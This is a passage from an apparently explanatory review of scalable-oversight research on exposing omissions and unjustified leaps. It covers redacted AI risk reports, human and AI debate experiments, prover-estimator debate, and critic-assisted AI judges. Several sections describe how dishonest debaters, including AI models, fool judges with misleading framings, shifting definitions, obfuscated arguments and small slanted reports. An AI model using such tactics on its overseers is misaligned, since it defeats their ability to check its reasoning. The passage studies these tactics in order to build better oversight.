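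Assuming the worst would also have misled the reader. Anyone who concluded from the missing examples that the overall risk was high would have disagreed with reviewers who had seen them. The examples weakened one part of Anthropic's support for its conclusion, but Jurkovic and colleagues accepted that conclusion mainly for a different reason. A judge should therefore count silence against the subclaim it concerns, then ask how much the conclusion depends on that subclaim.

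A sceptical reading can work on a vague statement, as the report's treatment of AI research shows. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. A reader worried about rapid acceleration could have assumed the worst consistent with that, a factor just under two, which was almost exactly the private version's central estimate. But the private version also called a factor above two plausible, which the reader could not have worked out from the public wording. It is also unclear which way Anthropic's incentives pointed, since a company might want regulators to see a low figure and investors to see a high one.

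Reviewers can make such silences easier to interpret by describing what they had to leave out. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Like the "missing line" labels that helped models find deleted text, the table shows readers where the gaps are, though they still have to trust METR about what the evidence means.

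METR can sometimes rule out important omissions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing important to its conclusions was redacted except where noted, so a reader doesn't have to guess whether an unmentioned redaction matters.

Anthropic also had the right to redact the October review of its misalignment argument or veto its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed this, and said that Anthropic had made no redactions and that they had not changed any conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text. Readers can therefore rule out one reason to doubt what METR published. But if Anthropic had vetoed the review, readers might never have known to ask for it.

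## Can structured debate and cross-examination expose a missing link?

A rival who wants the opposite verdict has a reason to reveal what a presenter left out. In 2019 an OpenAI team including Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested whether such a rival helps a judge who doesn't understand the subject. People played the roles that Irving and colleagues had proposed for AI models. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a tricky physics question, and another defended a worse answer with any argument that might work. A judge who knew less physics had to decide which answer was better.

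One question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts while floating in water. The team wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

### What went wrong in free-form debates

At first the debaters took turns writing a few sentences each. The dishonest debater often dodged a question by pretending to misunderstand it or by asking a new one, and the judge lost track of who had answered what. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably identify the right answer.

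Dishonest debaters also set up a misleading framework for the question and filled it with true statements. The honest debater could check every statement and find nothing wrong, because the mistake was in how the dishonest debater had broken down the problem. This worked especially well when the dishonest debater went first, since the honest one then spent the debate attacking that framework instead of explaining the right answer.

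### Letting the opponent attack the structure

By the end of 2019 the team had stricter rules:

1. Both debaters give their answers and supporting subclaims at the same time, so neither can set the framework for the other.
2. Each debater reads the other's argument and can object to a subclaim or to the structure of the argument.
3. The debaters concede some objections and contest others. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the debaters drop everything else.
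4. After a fixed number of rounds, or when no objections remain, the judge decides who is right about the last narrow point. Whoever wins that point wins the debate.

To expose missing support, an opponent must be able to challenge whether the subclaims justify the conclusion. Suppose the software engineers debate an opponent who can only challenge the subclaims themselves. The phones and the tablets did pass their tests, so the opponent loses whichever subclaim they choose. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe the same problem and a later rule that addresses it. Under that rule, every round includes an extra question about which answer is better given the subclaims. The opponent can choose that question and say that laptops are supported too. The next round is then about whether they are, and the manager can settle it by opening the support policy.

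Narrowing the dispute also lets a judge rule on arguments far too long to read. If an argument has 1,048,576 steps, an opponent who knows where the mistake is can choose the half that contains it, then half of that half, and reach a single step after 20 rounds. In an idealised debate, both debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge can only make quick checks. Irving and colleagues proved that such a debate can give the right answer to any problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

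The team told judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, and so to accept anything both debaters agreed on. This saves judges a lot of work, but an omission that neither debater notices will go unchallenged.

### Five primes or four?

Stricter rules exposed a problem with ambiguous words. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10. There are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The debater offers two subclaims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and that there are two between 5 and 10. Whether these are true depends on what "between" means:

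| Which range includes 5? | Primes in the lower range | Primes in the upper range | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower only | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | The upper subclaim is false |
| Upper only | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | The lower subclaim is false |
| Both | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | Both subclaims are true, but they count 5 twice |
| Neither | 2, 3 | 7 | Both subclaims are false, and neither range covers 5 |

No reading supports the conclusion. If both ranges include 5, the correct total is

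3 + 2 − 1 = 4

and the leap is from two true counts to a false sum. But the dishonest debater can change readings to suit the objection. Asked to defend the lower subclaim, they list 2, 3 and 5. Asked to defend the upper one, they list 5 and 7. If the opponent objects to the sum, they can say that the ranges obviously don't overlap. Each reply sounds fine by itself, and the judge is looking at only one part of the argument.

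The team's remedy was *cross-examination*. When an AI debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater, which the opponent can question later. The copy has no record of which objection the debate went on to pursue, so it can't interpret the statement in whatever way would best answer that objection. The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge sees only the answers that a debater quotes.

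In one example, the opponent asks a copy of the other debater what "between 5 and 10" means, and the copy answers that it means more than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the opponent challenges the upper subclaim and wins. If the copy had included 5 in both ranges, the opponent would have objected that the sum counts 5 twice. If several copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

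The same trick came up in the physics debates. A dishonest debater argued that water would spill from a tub after air escaped from a floating iceberg, because the iceberg would then displace more water. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more once the air has gone, but the total doesn't necessarily rise, because the air no longer displaces any. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. The honest debater found this hard to explain within a tight word limit. With cross-examination, they could find out which meaning the other debater had committed to before deciding whether to attack a subclaim or the inference drawn from it.

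Nobody can save a copy of a person, so if an answer surprised the opponent, the human debaters could instead go back to the original statement and replay the debate from there. Barnes and Christiano also describe using a teammate who has read the debate only up to that statement and must answer in the debater's place.

In the idealised theory, cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which computer scientists believe is larger. The practical evidence is weaker. The team was looking for failures in the rules and fixing them, and had given up statistical comparisons early on, so its examples show how cross-examination can expose a shifting definition but not how often it does.

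### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Later experiments measured accuracy in a setting where debaters could easily leave things out. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave debaters a science-fiction story and a hard two-choice question about it. The judge could not read the story. Each debater could quote short extracts, which the software confirmed were genuine, and a round of debate could reveal about 1.8% of an average story. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debating team.

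For comparison, some judges talked with a single *consultant*, who had read the story and argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with AI debaters and consultants, and also tested judges who had no help.

| Experiment | No help | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
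| Michael and colleagues: human debaters, human judges | – | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI debaters, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI debaters, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The judges' mistakes suggest that debate helps partly by exposing omissions. Michael and colleagues attribute 52% of the errors with human consultants to the consultant withholding relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues found that judges' most common error with a consultant was failing to get the key quotations from one arguing for the wrong answer. A judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know what to ask for, but an opposing debater has read it and can quote the passage.

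For example, suppose a captain in a story turns a ship around. One debater wants the judge to believe that the ship was short of fuel, and quotes the captain telling the crew so. The opponent quotes a later page on which the captain admits lying about the fuel. The judge now has evidence of the omission and can check it by reading two sentences.

This works only if the source contains such a passage, the passage is short enough to quote, and the opponent finds it. Opponents often failed to find it. In 46% of the errors in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. With AI debaters, the most common cause of error was a weak case for the right answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations.

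If nobody ran a laptop test, an opponent can quote the line of the support policy that lists laptops and then challenge the engineers to quote a test. The opponent has to challenge them this way because missing evidence can't itself be quoted.

The quotations also need to be genuine. When Khan and colleagues had AI debaters argue without them, AI judges became less accurate, because debaters with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations, without arguments. This is a problem for using debate to expose unjustified leaps, since an opponent usually needs to explain why a step doesn't follow. But in a reading test, the right passage often settles the question without an explanation.

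Khan and colleagues also let some human judges question the debaters after each round, which made no difference to accuracy. But these debaters knew how the debate was going, so the result is weak evidence about cross-examining saved copies.

### When the judge already has the information

Debate helps much less when the judge can see everything the debaters can. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using AI debaters and mostly weaker AI judges. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, the judge did better with debate than alone, but not as well as when given the article. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave a small advantage or none.

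Debate still beat a single consultant on every set. Kenton and colleagues think this was an easy comparison for debate to win, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. They also tested debaters and consultants who chose their own answers. Judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice in a debate than with a consultant.

These results suggest that debate is better at supplying a missing fact than at helping a judge recognise a bad inference. This has to be inferred from the kinds of question on which debate helped, because none of these experiments measured how often judges caught omissions or unjustified leaps. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude from the evidence up to then that the gains had not carried over to settings where judges and debaters have similar information.

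More recent AI judges don't benefit consistently either. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' answers before and after a debate, so that debate isn't credited with answers the judges already had right. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

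### When the opponent knows there is a flaw but cannot find it

All the rules so far rely on an opponent who can find the flaw. After improving their rules for another year, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a dishonest debater can often keep the opponent from finding it. They call this problem *obfuscated arguments*. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is flawed.

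Take an argument with 1,024 steps, of which 16 are wrong and scattered at random. If the opponent knows where they are, ten rounds of halving will always lead the judge to a wrong step. An opponent who doesn't know must choose halves at random, and on average loses half of the remaining errors each time. The expected number left after ten rounds is

16 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 16 / 1,024 ≈ 0.016

so the judge finds a wrong step in about one debate out of 64. In the other 63, the last step is correct and the dishonest debater wins.

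RSA-2048, the product of two huge primes, gives a simple illustration. Quick tests can show that a number has factors without finding them, so both debaters can know that RSA-2048 has some. The dishonest debater picks a suitable number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these subclaims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be close to being able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because the honest and dishonest arguments look so different.

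They also give a general recipe, which is more worrying for anyone trying to find a missing link. To argue for a false conclusion F, the dishonest debater picks a related statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, then makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Claim 1 is a false statement if A is false, and claim 2 is an unjustified leap if A is true. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell whether to attack a fact or an inference. The debater can then split each claim in the same way, which gives four claims with exactly one fault among them. After ten rounds of splitting, only one of 1,024 claims is faulty.

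A judge who distrusts long, complicated arguments may reject honest ones. Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments about the same physics questions were long and complicated too. In two that they wrote out, they had reached about 30 points with less than half of the argument expanded. An honest debater may know the answer from long experience with similar problems, but must still justify it in steps that a beginner can follow. So a judge may see two elaborate arguments, each with an opponent who insists that there must be a mistake somewhere, and have no good way to tell which one is honest.

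Barnes and Christiano therefore think that a judge can trust only arguments in which a random search would find a flaw if there were one. Such an argument is either short or so robust that it can't be wrong unless many of its steps are wrong.

One solution is to make debaters write out the whole argument in advance, in terms the judge can understand. The opponent can then quote any unsupported sentence. This removes the obfuscation, but it works only for arguments short enough to write out in full, so most of the benefit of debate is lost.

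### Making the presenter answer the doubt

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. The presenter, or *prover*, still divides the claim into subclaims. The opponent, or *estimator*, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the subject of the next round, and a person judges the last claim directly.

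The prover earns points for spotting errors in the estimates. In a simplified game with one round, the prover's reward for saying that an estimate is too low is

reward = outcome − estimate

where the outcome is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever the prover picks, the expected reward is

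0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.09 − 0.09 = 0

Now suppose all ten are true and the prover knows it. If the estimator still gives each a 90% probability, the prover gains 0.1 every time. An honest prover can gain from unfounded doubts, but one who has hidden a flaw from everybody, including themselves, can't. The full game also rewards the prover for spotting inconsistencies between one round's estimates and the next, so the estimator can't quietly change position.

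Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to reviewing computer code. A reviewer may suspect a bug without being able to find it. In their system, the reviewer can say so, and the programmer has to provide enough tests to overcome the doubt.

### Stable and delicate arguments

The prover's advantage shrinks as the number of subclaims grows. If there are 1,000 subclaims and any one of them could sink the conclusion, the estimator can reject the whole argument while giving each subclaim a 99.9% chance of being true. An honest prover then gains only 0.001 for proving one of them. The guarantee for honest provers therefore needs an assumption called *stability*. If each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the chance of getting the conclusion wrong must be at most

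ρ × ε

for some small number ρ.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of deciding whether most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. Take 99 studies, 66 of them favourable. To overturn the majority, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong. If each has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, we should expect at most 66ε wrong ones, and the chance of 17 or more is at most

66ε / 17 ≈ 3.9ε

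so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 are favourable, one mistake overturns the majority, and the limit becomes 50ε. With a 2% chance of error in each study, the first limit is about 8% and the second is 100%, which tells the judge nothing.

Many good arguments are delicate in this way. A mathematical proof with 50 essential steps fails if any step fails, so its ρ is 50. If the prover can find only unstable arguments, the system rejects even a true conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as erring on the side of safety, but for a judge it is a false alarm. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for less exact evidence.

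An early version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong, and the researchers published a correction in July 2026. The corrected guarantee applies on average over many questions, so it doesn't protect the judge on any particular question. It also lets the estimator use computing that grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. For ten subclaims that factor is about a billion, so a prover could not put all 99 studies into one round.

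*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a simpler system with a guarantee for each question. The critic can either dispute a subclaim or object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. If the argument is too sensitive, the presenter loses. A presenter who relies on 50 out of 99 papers would lose this way, even if all 50 were sound.

With 66 favourable papers, the critic just picks one of them at random. If the majority is really against the claim, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so the critic has about a one in four chance of picking a bad one. If the debate continues through three levels of equally stable arguments, the chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least about

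(1/4)³ = 1/64

Running the debate about 300 times would then almost certainly expose the error, while checking everything could mean examining 99³ (970,299) claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no system can do substantially better if it can only ask human judges for verdicts and knows nothing about how they reach them.

Both papers are theoretical. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to future work to find out whether language models can learn to debate this way and how many real arguments are stable enough.

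### Who checks that the subclaims are enough?

These theorems help a judge find false subclaims, but they assume that the subclaims, if true, would settle the question. In Li and colleagues' system, everyone agrees at the start on a rule for combining the subclaims, such as a majority vote. People must be able to verify easily that the rule gives the right answer, and the rule can reject any set of subclaims for which they can't. In effect, the system checks separately whether the subclaims are sufficient before the debate begins.

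Suppose the presenter lists 99 favourable papers and leaves out another 100, most of them unfavourable. Every statement about the 99 may be true, and no amount of random checking among them will reveal the missing papers.

The presenter could add a side claim, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for assurance cases, that these 99 are all the published papers. This costs surprisingly little stability. The chance of a wrong conclusion is now at most

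3.9ε + ε = 4.9ε

and a critic using Li and colleagues' method would examine the side claim in about one debate out of five. An unlisted paper would then be a witness against it. But somebody has to think of adding the side claim. The rule that lets an opponent attack the structure of an argument is more flexible, because the opponent can raise the missing papers without anyone having planned for them.

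Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can leave the judge with a one-sided picture. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can often win in several ways, and can choose among them for reasons other than winning. An opponent of the software engineers might win by mentioning the laptops, without ever mentioning the customer whose tablet the update wiped. The manager would rightly reject the update, but might approve the next version once the laptops passed their tests.

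Holland and colleagues analyse a mathematical model of debate in which the judge penalises a debater only for errors above a certain size. A debater can slant many small reports within that margin and still win, and the total effect can grow with the number of rounds. They propose looking for a consistent slant across several rounds, which limits this strategy but gives the judge more work.

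## What must a critic supply for an objection about missing support to succeed?

An opponent who has noticed the missing laptops still has to convince a judge who hasn't. To do that, a critic needs to supply something that the judge can check quickly and that would be hard to produce against a sound argument. Saying only that the evidence is insufficient isn't enough, because a critic could say that about any argument, and the judge would have to go through the whole argument to find out whether it was true.

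### Witnesses for a gap

A false statement often has an obvious witness, such as a failed test in the log. A gap can have a witness too.

The critic can point to an *uncovered case*, such as the laptops listed in the support policy. Such a case shows that the support is incomplete, although the update may still work on those laptops.

A stronger witness is a *situation in which every subclaim holds and the conclusion fails*. If the subclaims are S₁ to Sₙ and the conclusion is C, the critic describes a situation w for which

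S₁(w) ∧ … ∧ Sₙ(w) ∧ ¬C(w)

where ¬ means "not". This can expose an unjustified leap even if no case is missing. For example, if the engineers only checked that devices start up, the critic can describe an update that passes on every device but deletes the owner's files.

The situation the critic describes can be hypothetical. If the engineers claim that their tests guarantee safety, the situation only has to be possible. If they claim that the tests make safety likely, the situation also has to be likely enough to matter, and a judge can dismiss a far-fetched one.

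The critic can also *name a step that has no support*, such as the jump to "3 divides n" in the student's proof. The judge can confirm this quickly in a four-line proof, but in a long argument the reason could appear anywhere, so the critic can't easily prove that it is absent. If the critic is mistaken, the presenter can point to the line that gives the reason, and the judge then only has to compare that line with the step.

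### When no witness exists

No one can give a counterexample to a conclusion that is true in every possible situation, such as the student's theorem. A critic can still name the unsupported step, or show that the same reasoning would prove something false, as the student's reasoning does when 3 is replaced with 4.

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, call a field *witness-admitting* if its wrong answers have witnesses that a judge can verify from a short excerpt. They count much of mathematics and programming as witness-admitting, but not matters of taste, or claims that something exists when the presenter doesn't produce it. Suppose a presenter says that a certain key opens some lock in the building, without saying which lock. If this is false, the critic can't prove it with any single lock and would have to try them all.

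Sometimes a witness exists but the critic can't find it, as in the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano studied. Similarly, a critic may suspect that a safety case omits a hazard but be unable to name one. The critic can still object that the engineers never described how they searched for hazards.

### A critic who changes what the judge checks

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge that can see the whole problem and the proposed answer. The test used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles that require a model to work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. One model, the presenter, answered each problem. In one condition, it then defended its answer alone. In the other, a second copy of the model acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer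 and gave its reasons.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts, so a judge that accepts everything gets a low score. The table shows how many points the critic added in each of five pairings. The critics' detection and false-alarm rates can be calculated from the published counts.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Gain | Critic's detection rate | Critic's false-alarm rate | Judge did its own checking, no critic | Judge did its own checking, with critic |
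|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 73% | 5% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 78% | 1% | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 49% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 47% | 4% | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 63% | 16% | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the puzzle estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 6 to 23 points and 6 to 26 points. The last two are indistinguishable from zero. Where critics helped, they mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. For the larger Qwen pairing, wrong acceptances fell from 16.0% of all verdicts to 8.7%.

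A critic has to know something that the judge doesn't. The Opus and gpt-oss critics caught about the same share of wrong answers, but their judges differed in how many they caught when only the presenter spoke. The Opus judge caught about 30%, so a critic that caught 49% had something to add. The gpt-oss judge already caught about 58%, more than its critic did.

The judge also has to check what the critic tells it. The last two columns show how often judges that reached the right verdict had done their own checking, such as tracing the code. In the two pairings that didn't benefit from a critic, judges did much less checking with a critic than without one, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. Claude Opus made these assessments and nobody compared them with human ones, but a small measurement error couldn't explain the drop from 82% to 31%.

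The study can't separate the effects of these two conditions, because both held in three of the five pairings and both failed in the other two. The three successful pairings also had the most capable models, so capability, rather than either condition, might explain the results.

One programming problem shows what a good objection can do. It gives two numbers, n and s, and asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. A tree has one node at the top, and every other node hangs from exactly one node above it. A node's subtree size counts that node and everything below it. The smallest possible total comes from hanging every other node directly from the top one, which gives

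n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1

The presenter's program rejected totals below n, but it should have rejected all totals below 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the three examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, found that they all worked, and accepted the program. The missing condition made no difference on any of these inputs.

The critic pointed out that the minimum is 2n − 1. The judge derived this itself and traced the program with n = 3 and s = 3. The program produced a tree whose total was 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the judge rejected it. According to the paper, the judge thought of this test, but according to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's shorter account of the study, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the critic gave a concrete failing case. In either account, the judge could confirm the gap with a little arithmetic once the critic had pointed it out.

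### A correct objection that the judge ignored

In another problem, the presenter's three-line program gave the right answer for every n ≥ 1, but at n = 0 it printed 4 instead of 1. The critic named this case and gave the right answer, but wrongly said that the program would print 0.

The gpt-oss-20B judge then wrote a table of checks. In the row for n = 0, it wrote that the program had a special rule for that case and printed 1, but the program has no such rule. The judge rejected the objection and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

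The critic had supplied a nearly perfect witness, and anyone who ran the program would have seen the failure. When a witness is an input to a program, the people who set up the debate could have a computer run the program on that input and show the judge the result. Critics' claims about what a program does also need this check. In one debate, a critic traced a correct program but left out a line that updates a counter, and concluded that the program gave the wrong output. The presenter pointed out the missing line, but the critic repeated the same faulty trace.

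Later speeches rarely changed a verdict. Elasky and colleagues compared full debates with a version in which the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening message. In the three pairings where critics helped, the two versions produced the same verdict on 94–99% of problems, and their scores were statistically indistinguishable. So for problems short enough for the judge to see in full, a critic should put the witness in the first message. Later rounds may still be useful in very long arguments, where Barnes and Christiano used them to narrow the dispute. The models also weren't trained to debate, and training might make their replies more useful.

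### When judges insist on a counterexample

In the programming debates, the judge's instructions required "a concrete failing input with a traced wrong output" for rejection. A general argument that the program might fail was not enough. This protects presenters from vague complaints, but a critic who shows only that nobody has tested a case would lose.

The demand may also encourage judges to invent counterexamples. In one debate, both the presenter and the critic correctly said that a program worked. The judge overruled them because it thought one line would overwrite the wrong item in a list, although the line above prevented that.

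Elasky and colleagues then removed four instructions from the prompt, including the one about failing inputs. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's score rose from 0.692 to 0.774 when only the presenter spoke and changed little when there was a critic, so the critic's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. But the gpt-oss judge did worse with the shorter prompt, partly because it more often gave its verdict in an unreadable format. Because they removed all four instructions at once, it's unclear which ones caused the changes.

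A counterexample also requires an agreed right answer. One benchmark task asked for a series of dates that included both endpoints, so 1 to 10 January should give ten days, but the task's test accepted only nine. A critic could therefore truthfully report that a correct program failed the test. Elasky and colleagues flagged problems of some kind in 646 of that benchmark's 1,140 tasks and did not use the benchmark for their main results.

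Letting an objection succeed only if the answer is false causes even more trouble when the answer is right but the reasoning isn't. In trial debates about mathematics, models often reached correct answers through steps that made no sense. In one debate, the presenter assumed without proof that a certain sequence gave the maximum, and the critic did not object. The final number was right, and the judge was voting only on that number, so a critic who had rejected the answer because of the unproved step would have lost.

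### Winning because the answer cannot be checked

In Marro and colleagues' system, eight AI models write mathematics questions, answer one another's questions and criticise the answers. A critic can win by showing that an answer contains an error. It can also win by making an *obscurity claim*, in which it argues that the judge can't verify the answer with reasonable effort because important steps or assumptions are missing, unexplained or too vague. The critic must identify the gap, for example a major claim with no justification or an undefined symbol.

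A critic of the student's proof could use this rule to object to the jump to "3 divides n", even though the theorem is true. The student couldn't rescue the proof by explaining the fact about prime numbers during the debate, because the judges must treat a later repair as confirmation that the critic was right. This gives presenters a reason to include their support from the start. This approach is harsher than Huang and Yang's system, where the author of a proof gets the report and can fill the gap.

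The instructions also require the critic to find the right gap. An objection that a proof is circular fails if the proof's actual fault is a missing case. A critic who makes several objections wins if at least one is sound, which could encourage long lists of complaints. Marro and colleagues therefore allow judges to reject a critique with too many claims, though they saw no such critiques in their experiment.

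The published figures don't show how often judges upheld obscurity claims, only the totals for all objections to answers. Critics objected to 618 answers. Other AI models, acting as judges, upheld 566 of the objections, rejected 10 and sent 44 to people because the judges disagreed. These published outcomes add up to 620, not 618, but either total gives an uphold rate of about 91–92% before the human decisions.

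That rate would be a poor predictor for obscurity claims. Many of the answers came from weak models such as GPT-3.5, whose mistakes are easy to demonstrate, and the critics reviewed and revised their objections before submitting them. People also agree more easily that a calculation is wrong than on how much explanation an answer needs. Like the mathematicians who disagreed about the student's proof, an expert judge might find an argument clear when a beginner could not check it.

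An answer that survives criticism may still be wrong. Marro and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, to check pairs of answers that nobody had refuted for contradictions. It flagged 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%), and at least one answer in any contradictory pair must be wrong. Contradictions were rarer among the strongest models' answers (at most 0.4% of pairs) than in pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5 (at least 14.5%).

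### Separating the search from the check

If a judge has to both find a flaw and decide whether it matters, instructions that make it better at one task can make it worse at the other. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the two tasks to separate parts of a system.

The first part, the *proposer*, searches a mathematical solution for possible errors. It examines the whole solution, then each half, and can divide the halves again. It sees the full solution each time, so it can check whether a reason missing from one part appears in another. It is meant to suggest many errors, including doubtful ones.

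The second part, the *validator*, checks one suggested error at a time and classifies it as not real, minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system runs this check 16 times for each suggestion and records the share of runs that return "serious". The solution's score is the highest such share among its suggested errors, since one serious error is enough to reject it.

Nie and colleagues used *AUROC* to measure how much easier the validator's task is. AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen flawed item than to a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On research-level problems, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on suggested errors. The two figures describe different sets of items, so part of the difference may reflect which errors the proposer happened to suggest. But the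 difference fits the idea that a judge does better when given a specific objection than when asked whether anything is wrong.

The practical benefit is less work for human experts, who review every solution that the system passes. Let p be the share of solutions that are valid, r the share of invalid solutions that the system rejects, and f the share of valid solutions that it rejects by mistake. The number of reviews for each valid solution that reaches the experts is

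1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / [p(1 − f)]

Suppose 10% of solutions are valid, and the system may reject no more than 5% of those. On problems from the Putnam, an American university competition, a baseline that let gpt-oss-120b vote 16 times on each whole solution rejected 38.4% of invalid solutions. The split system rejected 70.4%. The experts' work would be

1 + (0.9 × 0.616) / (0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 6.8

reviews per valid solution with the baseline, and

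1 + (0.9 × 0.296) / (0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 3.8

with the split system. With no filter they would need 10. After Nie and colleagues trained the validator to recognise serious errors, the system rejected 89.6% of invalid Putnam solutions, which would reduce the work to about 2.0 reviews.

These figures are probably optimistic. Nie and colleagues chose the rejection threshold using the same solutions they tested it on. The valid Putnam solutions were official ones, while AI models wrote the invalid ones, so differences in style may have helped the system tell them apart. On the research-level problems, rejection of invalid solutions rose from 35.9% to 58.0% without training. Under the same assumptions, that would reduce the number of reviews from about 7.1 to 5.0.

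The validator can confirm only the errors that the proposer suggests. On a third set of problems, the untrained validator had already reached the limit set by the proposer, and training it brought no improvement. Nie and colleagues count missing support together with every other kind of error, so their rejection rates don't show how well the proposer finds omissions. Chen and colleagues' experiments, in which models had to think of words missing from a list, suggest that omissions may be harder to propose than errors in the text.

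Nie and colleagues also applied the method, using stronger models, to 11 mathematics papers from OpenAI and found a mistake in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions remained valid after revision. A critic who had to refute the main conclusion to win could not have won on any of these papers.

### Objections to research papers

Outside mathematics, a critic often has to argue that a conclusion goes beyond its evidence. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system that looks for unacknowledged limitations in machine-learning papers. Five AI critics specialise in scope, methods, theory, reproducibility and fairness respectively. A critic must quote the paper for each concern it raises. An *advocate* replies on the authors' behalf, and the critic then revises or withdraws the concern. Another model decides whether the concern stands and whether to pursue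 it further, and a final review can correct its category or severity.

In one example, a paper's abstract claimed "high-fidelity generation" of audio. The critic pointed out that the experiments covered only singing and single instruments playing one note at a time. The advocate replied that the authors had presented broader use as a future direction. The critic then argued more narrowly that the claim was misleading even for audio, because nobody had tested several instruments together. A judge can check this by comparing the quoted claim with the list of experiments.

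The researchers tested the system on 100 papers, comparing its concerns with limitations that peer reviewers or later papers had pointed out. The system found 36.1% of these limitations within its first ten concerns for each paper, and 40.3% of all the concerns it raised matched a listed limitation. A single model that worked through the five categories in turn found 32.6% of the limitations, and 22.5% of its concerns matched. The system's main advantage was therefore that it raised fewer unmatched concerns. Some unmatched concerns may still have been valid, because reviewers don't notice everything.

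The researchers didn't test the system without the advocate, so the size of its contribution is unknown. When they replaced the five specialists with one generalist but kept the debate, the share of known limitations found fell to 7.6%. Part of the drop may have come from the generalist raising fewer concerns, but the result suggests that an exchange with an advocate can't make up for a poor initial search.

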